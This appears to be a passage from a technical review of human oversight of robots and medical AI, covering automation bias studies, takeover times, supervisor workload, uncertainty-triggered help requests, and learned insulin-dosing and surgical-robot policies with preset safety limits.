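
When a robot asks a person for help, the quality of the answer depends on how much time and attention that person has. Supervisors do one of four jobs. One is the approver, who answers every proposal, such as a route or a surgical cut, while the robot waits. If each decision takes 20 seconds, an approver working without a break can handle 180 an hour.

A supervisor with a veto has limited time to use it. If, for example, the corridor robot displays each new route for five seconds before setting off, the supervisor has to notice the display, compare the route with the scene and press a button in that time. A supervisor who takes over when alerted can do other work until the alarm sounds, but then has to understand the situation from scratch. A supervisor of several robots must also choose which one to watch, and misses what the others do in the meantime.

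Many of the controlled experiments on approval come from medicine, where researchers can show doctors a wrong suggestion without putting a patient at risk. Researchers have studied takeovers mainly in driving simulators.

### Approving a wrong suggestion

Surgical AI systems rely on the surgeon to catch their mistakes. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that automation bias can defeat this safeguard, especially when a suggestion is plausible but wrong.

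In an experiment by Morais, Godbole and colleagues, summarised in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), nineteen surgeons judged still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The 20 frames carried overlays that showed where to cut and imitated an AI system's output. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, they made the right decision 65.4% of the time.

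These percentages imply that the surgeons saw about 160 correct overlays. Somebody who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons. This comparison counts all mistakes equally, although a wrong cut can injure a patient and refusing a good suggestion may waste only a few seconds.

The experiment was small, with 71 decisions from only 19 people. Even if the decisions were independent, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 71%, and the range is wider because some people made more than one decision. The surgeons also could not move the camera or pull tissue aside for a better view, as they would in an operation. The acceptance rates alone do not show why surgeons accepted a wrong overlay. Some may have deferred to the machine, while others may have chosen the same wrong line by themselves. Skill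 probably matters too. When surgeons rated AI overlays of anatomy in *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality*, novices tended to be more lenient.

If a surgical robot proposed 1,000 cuts, 50 of them wrong, and a supervisor accepted proposals at the rates in this experiment, about 30 of the wrong cuts would go ahead. The supervisor would also refuse about 219 of the 950 correct cuts, or 11 for every wrong cut stopped. The share of wrong cuts would fall only from 5% of those proposed to 4% of those made.

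Adding a second reviewer who must also approve each cut reduces the number of wrong cuts that go ahead from 30 to 18, if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. But some wrong suggestions look convincing to everybody, so the mistakes are not fully independent. The middle column of figures below assumes that half of the 50 wrong cuts are of this kind, and that each reviewer accepts 90% of them and about 31% of the rest, which keeps the average acceptance rate at 60.6%.

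| Reviewers who must all approve | Wrong cuts made, independent mistakes | Wrong cuts made, partly shared mistakes | Wrong cuts made, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 23 | 30 |
| 3 | 11 | 19 | 30 |

More reviewers also refuse more good proposals. With two independent reviewers, the number of correct cuts refused rises from 219 to 388.

A different kind of check can therefore be more useful than another person looking at the same image. A rule layer that measures the distance from the blade to the bile duct may miss some wrong cuts, but how convincing the overlay looks doesn't affect it. It loses part of this advantage if it locates the duct using the same unclear image that led to the AI system's error.

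### Experience and training

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues describe the best-known experiment on automation bias in reading medical images in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale based partly on how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

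*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with nine readers, who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans. The last two columns of the table show how often they rated a scan "unremarkable" when the AI system had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, and how often they did so without AI.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, false AI alarm |
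|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both tests, but it fully protected the most experienced readers only in the brain-scan test. Each percentage in that test rests on just 30 readings, so a modest effect on experts could have gone unnoticed. The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the harm, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and part of the difference is the help readers got from the right ones.

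The word "inexperienced" also covers a wide range of training. In the mammogram study, the inexperienced group was 11 radiologists who had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment*. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied 20 residents, who are doctors still learning their specialty, and found that the more advanced residents' odds of being swayed by the AI system were less than a tenth of the others'. However, the sample was small and the cases were written descriptions.

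Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group with the inserted errors reasoned less accurately. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

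People can be as quick to trust wrong advice from other people as from an AI system. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, credited either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The second reviewer in the surgical example should therefore judge each cut before learning what the first reviewer decided, so that the first reviewer's mistakes don't mislead the second.

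### What the machine does not mention

A supervisor can also miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI system failed to mark, they typically found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the system.

A robot's display could have the same effect. If it draws a box around every person the robot has detected, a supervisor may look only at the boxes and overlook a patient on the floor whom the robot missed. The study was small and the AI made unusually many errors in it, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

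Supervisors also refuse good advice. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 raised the median score for diagnostic reasoning only from 74% to 76%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and the trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little from it. The result suggests that adding a human approver to a robot can make its decisions worse on average, even if the approver stops some dangerous ones.

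AI prompts help when people can check them easily. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor only had to look at the marked spot. Sánchez suggests that checking a full diagnosis is much harder because it takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, and that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

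A robot maker can apply this by choosing what the supervisor sees. A message such as "Route clear, 94% confidence" is hard to check. A live picture with the planned path drawn on the floor takes a second or two to check, and it also shows any people the detector missed.

### From still images to moving robots

The medical experiments support some general expectations about people who supervise robots, because the tendencies they showed are not specific to mammograms. Supervisors will accept some plausible but wrong proposals, and they will look less carefully where the machine flags nothing. Experience will reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

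The percentages from the mammogram and gallbladder experiments do not apply to robots in service, because about 30% of the suggestions in those experiments were wrong and no patient depended on the answers. A robot in service might make a wrong proposal once in 10,000 decisions. Its supervisors could then become more trusting than the doctors were, since they would almost never see it fail.

Research on visual search suggests that rarity itself causes people to miss targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

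Time pressure is another difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. This figure cannot be compared with the 60.6% for the surgeons, because it leaves out cases that the expert had already got wrong. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger. It also moved the experts' answers further towards the AI's estimate. For example, an expert who first estimated 30% and then saw a suggestion of 50% might settle on 35% with time to think and 40% in a hurry.

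A supervisor can also change what the machine senses. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 people used the same AI-assisted ultrasound scanner on the same five patients. The AI system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and its advice did not improve the users' biopsy decisions. Experiments with prepared images leave out this effect. A person who steers a robot or points its camera also changes what it senses, so engineers have to test the person and the machine together.

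### Taking over and staying alert

Takeover experiments measure how long a person takes to respond when a machine hands back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. On average, drivers responded in a little under 3 seconds. They were faster in urgent situations and slower if they were holding a phone or another device. The average is nearly twice the 1.5 seconds that was already too long in the corridor example.

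These averages describe the first response, such as touching the wheel or brake, and many of the studies used emergencies. People take longer when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would have covered about 60 to 800 metres.

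Designers have to plan for slow drivers as well as average ones. A car that hands over control on a motorway must be able to keep driving safely until the person is ready, or stop safely by itself. The corridor robot has an easier option, since it can stop first and then call for help.

A supervisor who must watch continuously may miss more as time passes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small, regular steps and to report an occasional double step. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half hour. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash had a similar task, watching a car that drove itself correctly most of the time.

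Long reliance on a machine may also weaken the skills a person needs to take over from it. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed some colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics began using it. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before the clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a supervisor who rarely steers the robot by hand would need regular practice.

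### One supervisor for several robots

Employers save little if every robot needs its own supervisor. Fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), is a common estimate of how many robots one person can manage. One widely used version divides the time a robot can work alone by the time the person needs to deal with it, and adds one. If a delivery robot works alone for nine and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the estimate is 9.5/0.5 + 1, or 20 robots.

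That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots take turns. If calls come at random and each of the 20 robots needs help 5% of the time, then when one robot calls, there is a 62% chance that at least one other needs help at the same moment. With ten robots, the chance is still 37%. The true figures are higher, because waiting robots lengthen the queue.

If the robot has stopped somewhere harmless, waiting only causes a delay, but it is dangerous if the robot keeps moving or has stopped in front of a fire exit. The supervisor also needs time to recall what each robot was doing. A hurried supervisor can shorten the 30 seconds by approving without looking, and a company that measures only how many robots each person handles would record this as an improvement.

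One person can direct many more robots when each command goes to a whole group. In field exercises for OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, Julie Adams and colleagues studied people who each commanded a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles. The commanders' estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. They sent groups of vehicles on missions and did not check individual movements, so the result doesn't show that one person can catch a dangerous movement by one robot in a hundred.

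### Asking for help only when unsure

A robot that asks fewer questions leaves the supervisor more time for each one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early and influential method for deciding when a language-model planner should ask. Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one. The model lists several next steps and gives each a probability, perhaps 50% for the metal bowl, 40% for the plastic one and little for the others. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold. The robot acts if only one option remains, but here both bowls do, so it asks which one the person meant.

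Conformal prediction, described earlier, sets the threshold. The engineers collect example tasks with known answers and choose a threshold that keeps the right option on the list in, say, 85% of cases. If the person always picks the right option, the robot succeeds at least 85% of the time on average. In simulations and on physical robots, the method needed less help than other methods to reach a similar success rate.

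The guarantee holds only if the tasks are like the examples and the person answers correctly. If the robot asks in 20% of tasks and a distracted supervisor answers one question in ten wrongly, an extra 2% of all tasks can fail. KnowNo also doesn't catch confident mistakes. The porridge robot that mistook almond butter for honey would give "add the honey" a high probability and never ask.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) aims to improve the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Before acting, the planner retrieves examples of reasoning about similar tasks, including why a person judged one option safe and another unsafe. Combining this method with conformal prediction kept the statistical guarantee and reduced unnecessary questions. The method also made plans safer on a set of household tasks, but it still relies on the model recognising what is in front of it.

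### Making supervisors think, and testing whether they do

Supervisors can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The thyroid review recommends storing the first decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often advice changes a right answer into a wrong one. Aubreville could measure such reversals because the experts had first made their estimates alone. Those estimates did not prevent the reversals, so the evidence better supports recording a first judgement as a way to measure automation bias than as a way to stop it. Recording a first judgement also takes as long as deciding without a machine, which limits it to slow choices such as a surgical plan.

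Displays can direct a supervisor's attention to doubtful proposals. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT's suggestions for six cases. Three of the suggestions contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each suggestion, coloured according to the average rating by three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the suggestions, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

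The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light is in effect a second check that works only when the three models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT. A green light on a wrong suggestion could make a physician even less careful. Dratsch, quoted in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, proposes similar measures, such as showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

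Planting errors is a direct way to test a supervisor. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into luggage scans and tell the screener afterwards whether they caught them. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert during later periods when targets were rare. Surgeons may also benefit from seeing the right answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated language models' answers to heart-surgery cases and could revise their ratings after reading expert answers. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, which suggests that they had mainly been too trusting.

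It takes many planted errors to show that a supervisor is reliable. By the 3/*n* rule, a supervisor who catches all of 30 planted errors could still miss 10% of similar ones. Supervisors may also learn to recognise planted errors, which would make them seem more reliable than they are. On a physical robot, the software must discard a planted proposal even if the supervisor approves it, or the test could injure someone.

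## Trials of medical devices and surgical robots

An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose about every five minutes, and its software makes most of these adjustments without human approval, within limits that engineers set beforehand. In several randomised trials, learned policies have set these doses for people with diabetes. Learned surgical policies are at an earlier stage, and researchers have tested most of them on tissue outside the body.

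### How an insulin pump chooses a dose

In an artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose from recent readings, and a pump delivers the dose under the skin. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose. Insulin takes even longer to act, and the fast-acting types used in pumps start to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peak after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). The corridor robot can brake almost at once, but the algorithm has to choose doses whose main effect comes an hour or more later, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered.

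Most insulin pumps on sale are hybrids, which adjust the background flow of insulin automatically. Some also add correction doses, but the wearer still has to tell the pump about meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that people often misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal or forget to enter them.

Two kinds of dosing algorithm are common, and engineers write both by hand. One reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The other, model predictive control, uses equations that describe the patient's body to forecast glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast. In a crossover trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, the predictive kind kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the reactive kind. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ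 significantly between the two.

### Preset limits on insulin

The simplest limit caps the size of each dose. The study of virtual patients showed that such a cap can still allow far too much insulin over an hour. Pumps therefore also track insulin on board, which is the insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted.

If a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, the correct dose is 140/50, or 2.8 units. Five minutes later glucose is still about 250, because the insulin has not started to work. A pump that based each dose only on current glucose would give another 2.8 units, and after 15 minutes it would have given four doses, enough to lower glucose by 560 mg/dL. A pump that also subtracts insulin on board, the insulin already given that has yet to act, would give only the first dose.

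In robotics terms, the state includes both glucose and the insulin that has been delivered but has not yet acted, so a safe set has to account for both. The pump cannot measure the remaining insulin, so it estimates the amount from a standard curve, although people absorb insulin at different speeds. If the curve puts the remainder of a 2.8-unit dose at 40% after two hours and the true figure is 60%, the estimate is 0.56 units too low, and that insulin will lower glucose by a further 28 mg/dL.

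The usual fallback is to suspend insulin delivery when glucose is low. If glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it reaches 70 in 15 minutes, and the insulin of the past hour or two keeps working after the pump stops. Newer pumps therefore suspend delivery when they forecast a low. *Safety constraints for a control algorithm based drug delivery system* (2023), a patent, describes a rule layer that uses such forecasts. Even early suspension is a weaker fallback than a robot's brakes, because the pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot raise glucose, so the wearer has to eat something.

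Designers can also forbid a whole type of action. The basic algorithm of OpenAPS, an open-source system that people build themselves, cannot give a bolus, which is a dose of insulin delivered all at once. It can only change the background rate, and if a change is wrong, the next cycle can cancel any insulin the pump has not yet delivered.

*GlucOS* (2024) pairs a predictive machine-learning model with a simple, conservative one. The learned model may dose insulin ahead of time, but only within bounds that the conservative model sets. This is close to a Simplex design, except that the conservative model limits the learned one at all times instead of serving only as a backup.

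Studies seldom report how often such limits act on real patients. PEPPER advises on meal doses by comparing each meal with similar past cases. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one trial, safety limits restricted a median of 5% of PEPPER's recommendations. This is closer to the rate one would hope for than the 100% in the virtual-patient study, because a limit that acts on nearly every dose is in effect the controller.

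The safety layer can itself contain a learned model. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of two insulin pump systems that adjust for exercise. Both suspend insulin when a neural network predicts low glucose. Participants spent about 1% of their time below 70 mg/dL with either system. Because both systems had the same safety layer, the trial cannot show how much the layer contributed to this result.

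### A network that copies a trusted algorithm

The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas is a learned policy developed at the University of Virginia. Researchers ran the university's own predictive control algorithm for about 4.5 million simulated days and trained a neural network to give the same doses. Kovatchev and colleagues then tested the network on people in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024). Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes each spent 20 hours in a hotel using the network and 20 hours using the original algorithm, in random order, according to Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds*.

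Rodrigues and colleagues report that time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original, though Al-Dhaleai and colleagues give the figure for the original as 87.5%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.63 percentage points, or about nine minutes a day. Time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with the original, and there were no adverse events.

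A learned policy is much easier to check when it copies an existing algorithm, because the algorithm supplies the right output for every input. Most policies have no such reference. Engineers can generate as many test cases as they like and measure how far the copy's output differs from the original's. They can also run both versions side by side on a patient, as the researchers did in the hotel. Given the same readings, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin per hour, about 2% of the flow for somebody who uses 40 units a day.

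A small average difference is weak evidence about the worst case, however. The network made about 3,600 decisions in the hotel. If 3,599 of them had matched the original exactly and one had been 9 units too high, the average difference would still have been about 0.03 units per hour, and 9 units given by mistake could kill. No such error seems to have occurred, since nobody was harmed. But rare, large errors are the ones a dose cap catches best and 15 short sessions are least likely to reveal. Fifteen sessions without an adverse event are compatible with a true adverse-event rate of up to 18% per session. Kovatchev's team stressed that such a network needs external safety supervision.

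A perfect copy controls glucose only as well as the original, but the network computed each dose faster, in 1.4 milliseconds rather than 8.3. Either is fast enough for a five-minute cycle, but the chip inside a pump has little memory and power, so less computation is still useful. The network's running time is also easier to predict, because it always performs the same fixed calculation, whereas the original searches for its answer by repeated refinement.

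Kovatchev, quoted by Medical Xpress, hopes the network will learn from its wearer's data. That could improve control, but it would weaken the argument for safety. Once the network is meant to differ from the original, a difference is no longer evidence of an error, and engineers need another way to tell a better dose from a worse one.

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), by Pryor and colleagues, describes a network that needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for an earlier version. The network is part of a system called AIDANET. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small doses were within 0.0317 units of the earlier algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. For the patient in the earlier example, a difference of 0.0317 units would change glucose by less than 2 mg/dL.

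With a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day, and the 99% figure does not limit the size of their errors. The comparison also used recorded readings, so it tested one decision at a time and not the closed loop, where small errors in the same direction can add up. Forty-eight consecutive doses that were each 0.0317 units too high would deliver an extra 1.5 units over four hours, though both versions would start to compensate as glucose fell.

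Only a trial on people tests the whole loop. In this one, six participants used the network at home for a week and their usual treatment for another. Their glucose was in range 66.4% of the time with the network and 63.3% with usual treatment. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time with the network (23 minutes a day) and 0.9% with usual treatment (13 minutes a day). With six people, either difference could be due to chance. No serious adverse events occurred in 42 person-days on the network, which does not rule out a true rate of one per person every two weeks.

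A network this small should also suit the computer proofs described earlier. If each weight takes four bytes, the 11-kilobyte network has fewer than 3,000 weights, and its inputs are glucose readings and past doses, not images. A verifier could try to prove, for example, that the network never orders insulin when glucose is below 70 and falling. A successful proof would extend what was observed in the recorded doses to every possible reading.

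### Dosing without meal announcements

If the wearer of an automated insulin delivery system does not announce a meal, the software has to infer it from rising glucose. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a neural network that detects meals and orders a dose for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began. Insulin takes another 10 to 15 minutes to start working, so on average the dose takes effect more than half an hour after the meal begins.

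False alarms are the greater safety concern because each one triggers insulin when the person hasn't eaten. In this trial, 16.6% of detections were false, or about one every two days for somebody who eats three meals a day. Waiting for clearer evidence would reduce false alarms but delay the insulin even further.

AIDANET, an automated insulin delivery system, responds to a suspected meal with a quick priming dose and then continues its ordinary dosing, according to BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET*. *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) reports its largest published trial, FCL@Home. An earlier conference abstract, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, gives results for 34 adults and adolescents who used the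 system for five days in a supervised hotel and seven days at home. Their average glucose fell from 177.9 mg/dL with their usual pumps to 163.8 mg/dL with AIDANET, and the number of meal doses they gave themselves fell from four a day to none. They did not spend meaningfully more time with low glucose.

Suspending insulin was a weak fallback during exercise. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* reports that participants exercised 82 times during the supervised days, and that in 16 of those sessions their glucose fell below 70 and they had to stop and take sugar. Glucose never fell below 54. The pump could stop giving insulin but could not counteract the insulin already in the body, so safety in these sessions depended on participants taking sugar. Pumps that can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, would give the software a way to counter falling glucose.

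The trial compared a fully automatic network with the pumps participants already used, so its results cannot separate the effect of the network from the effect of automating mealtime insulin. A follow-up, TrialX's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*, will compare automatic, hybrid and mixed use of the same algorithm.

### Meal doses learned by trial and error

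A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not copy an existing example, so it could bring larger gains, but engineers have no reference to check it against.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a feasibility trial in which 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin doses recommended by a reinforcement learning system. Their average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL. The trial had no control group, and glucose often falls when people with poorly controlled diabetes enter hospital, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the fall was due to the doses.

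ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a narrower use that the University of Virginia group is trying, in which reinforcement learning sets only AIDANET's priming dose for meals. Sixteen adults are to use the standard system at home for a week, then both versions in random order during three days at a hotel, then the new version at home for another week. The trial was still enrolling in early 2026 and appears to have no published results.

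Letting the learned policy control only the priming dose is a sensible way to begin. If that dose has a fixed maximum, a bad policy can at worst give the maximum at every suspected meal. Engineers can calculate the consequences of that in advance, which they can't do for a policy that controls all the insulin.

Companies are also developing pumps that need no meal announcements, but a fully automatic pump does not necessarily use a learned policy. CamAPS HX, for example, runs on model predictive control. Twenty-four adolescents used it for eight weeks in the trial behind *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*. Insulet's new system adapts to the wearer without settings from a clinician, according to MedTech Dive, but adapting can mean just updating a few numbers in a fixed equation. In a trial of 24 people with type 2 diabetes, time in range averaged 68%, a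 24% improvement over injections. Insulet planned to start a pivotal trial, the large study that supports an application for approval, in 2026 and to launch the product in 2028. Medtronic had already begun a pivotal trial of its own system, Vivera.

| System | What chooses the dose | Learned? | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS HX | Model predictive control | No | 24, for 8 weeks |
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | Network that copies a predictive algorithm | Yes, from the algorithm | 15, for 20 hours |
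| AIDANET, miniature version | Smaller network of the same kind | Yes, from an algorithm | 6, for a week |
| AIDANET in FCL@Home | Neural-network-based system | Yes | 34, for 12 days |
| AIDANET with new priming dose | As above, with reinforcement learning for meals | Yes, partly by trial and error | 16 planned |
| Insulet's automatic system | Adaptive algorithm | Unclear | 24 |

### Systems that advise on doses

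Some systems recommend a dose and leave the decision to a person. In a hospital trial that Rodrigues and colleagues review, a machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. Their blood glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses senior specialists chose. Physicians adopted 98.9% of the system's recommendations, so their checks stopped at most 1.1%. The adoption rate doesn't show whether the physicians found the rest correct or had stopped checking closely.

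In a 12-week trial of ABC4D, which adapts mealtime insulin doses to the individual, users accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and their glucose control did not improve. Even if a learned policy gives good advice, it may lose its advantage when users reject more of that advice.

The largest improvement in the review came from a system that set doses by clinician-approved rules rather than a learned model. Patients reported their morning glucose to an Amazon Alexa speaker, which adjusted their dose. After eight weeks, 81.3% had reached their glucose target, compared with 25% of those under standard care. The speaker adjusted doses 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for the clinics, so the benefit probably came from applying simple rules more often.

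### A gallbladder robot with two models

A learned surgical policy has to work from camera images of soft tissue and move several instruments, whereas an insulin policy calculates a single dose from a few numbers. A wrong cut is also harder to correct than a wrong dose.

The best-known demonstration is *SRT-H*, which a Johns Hopkins University team led by Ji Woong Kim and Axel Krieger published in July 2025. The robot performed one phase of a gallbladder removal, in which it clipped the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder and cut between the clips. The team divided this phase into 17 steps. A high-level model generates short plain-language instructions from the camera images, such as the next step or a correction to move an arm left. A low-level model turns each instruction into movements. Both models learned from recordings of people doing the task.

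*SurgVIL* (2026) notes that the low-level model outputs movements relative to the instruments' current position. This suits the team's da Vinci robot because its joint sensors do not locate the instruments precisely. A policy that uses camera images of the instruments can tolerate the resulting position error, but a rule layer that has to keep a blade out of a certain area must add the error to its safety margin.

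The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and people intervened only to change its instruments. It often made mistakes, such as a poor grasp, but the high-level model detected them and instructed it to try again. A person can also correct the robot with a spoken instruction, which replaces the one from the high-level model.

Eight successes in eight attempts are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence. The robot's self-corrections are encouraging, but they work only for mistakes that can be undone, such as a missed grasp, and not for cutting the wrong duct.

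The design makes supervision practical, because a surgeon could approve the 17 written instructions one by one, or the robot could ask only before the cuts. A rule layer could also reject "cut the duct" until the clips are in place, just as the plan checks described earlier enforce an order of steps. Both checks require knowing whether the clips are in place and whether the tube in the image is the right one. Surgeons in the gallbladder experiment accepted most of the wrong cutting lines, so a human check is far from certain to catch a mistake about which tube to cut.

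### From dead tissue to live animals

Tissue outside the body does not bleed or move with breathing. Robots have operated on live animals. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, for example, joined sections of intestine in pigs, but it relied on planning and control that engineers had designed for the task.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports a learned policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits. Surgeons usually operate by hand, which leaves no record of how the instruments move, so the researchers attached a recording device to ordinary hand-held instruments and trained the policy on 849 demonstrations from live animals. The robot completed the operation in three of four rabbits, with its electric cutting tool switched on. It worked under shared autonomy, with a person keeping part of the control, so the three successes cannot be credited to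 the policy alone. Three successes in four trials are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

The team also tried training the policy first on tissue outside the body, but this did not change any of its decisions in the live operations. For this task at least, practice on dead tissue did not replace data from living animals. This matters for the gallbladder result, because a success rate measured on dead tissue may also be a poor guide to live surgery.

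Learned policies may reach patients sooner as assistants. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to grab the thread, pull it through and let go, as an assistant does at every stitch. The best of four policies, π0, completed 92% of stitches while working with a surgeon. At that rate it would fail about twice in a wound with 25 stitches, but the surgeon holds the needle and can pull the thread instead.

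### No-go boundaries

Some surgical robots already use preset rules to keep an instrument out of places where it could do harm. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists Mako (hip and knee replacements), Mazor (spine) and ROSA (brain) as systems that can follow predefined paths or stay within virtual boundaries. For a knee replacement, the surgeon plans the cuts on a scan of the patient's leg. During the operation, a camera tracks markers fixed to the bones, and a computer uses their positions to locate the planned boundary. When the saw reaches the boundary, the robot arm resists the surgeon's hand.

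The layer works the same way no matter what proposes the movement, so it could restrict a learned policy as well as a surgeon. It depends on bone being rigid, because a marker on one part of a rigid bone gives the position of every other part, as long as the marker does not slip.

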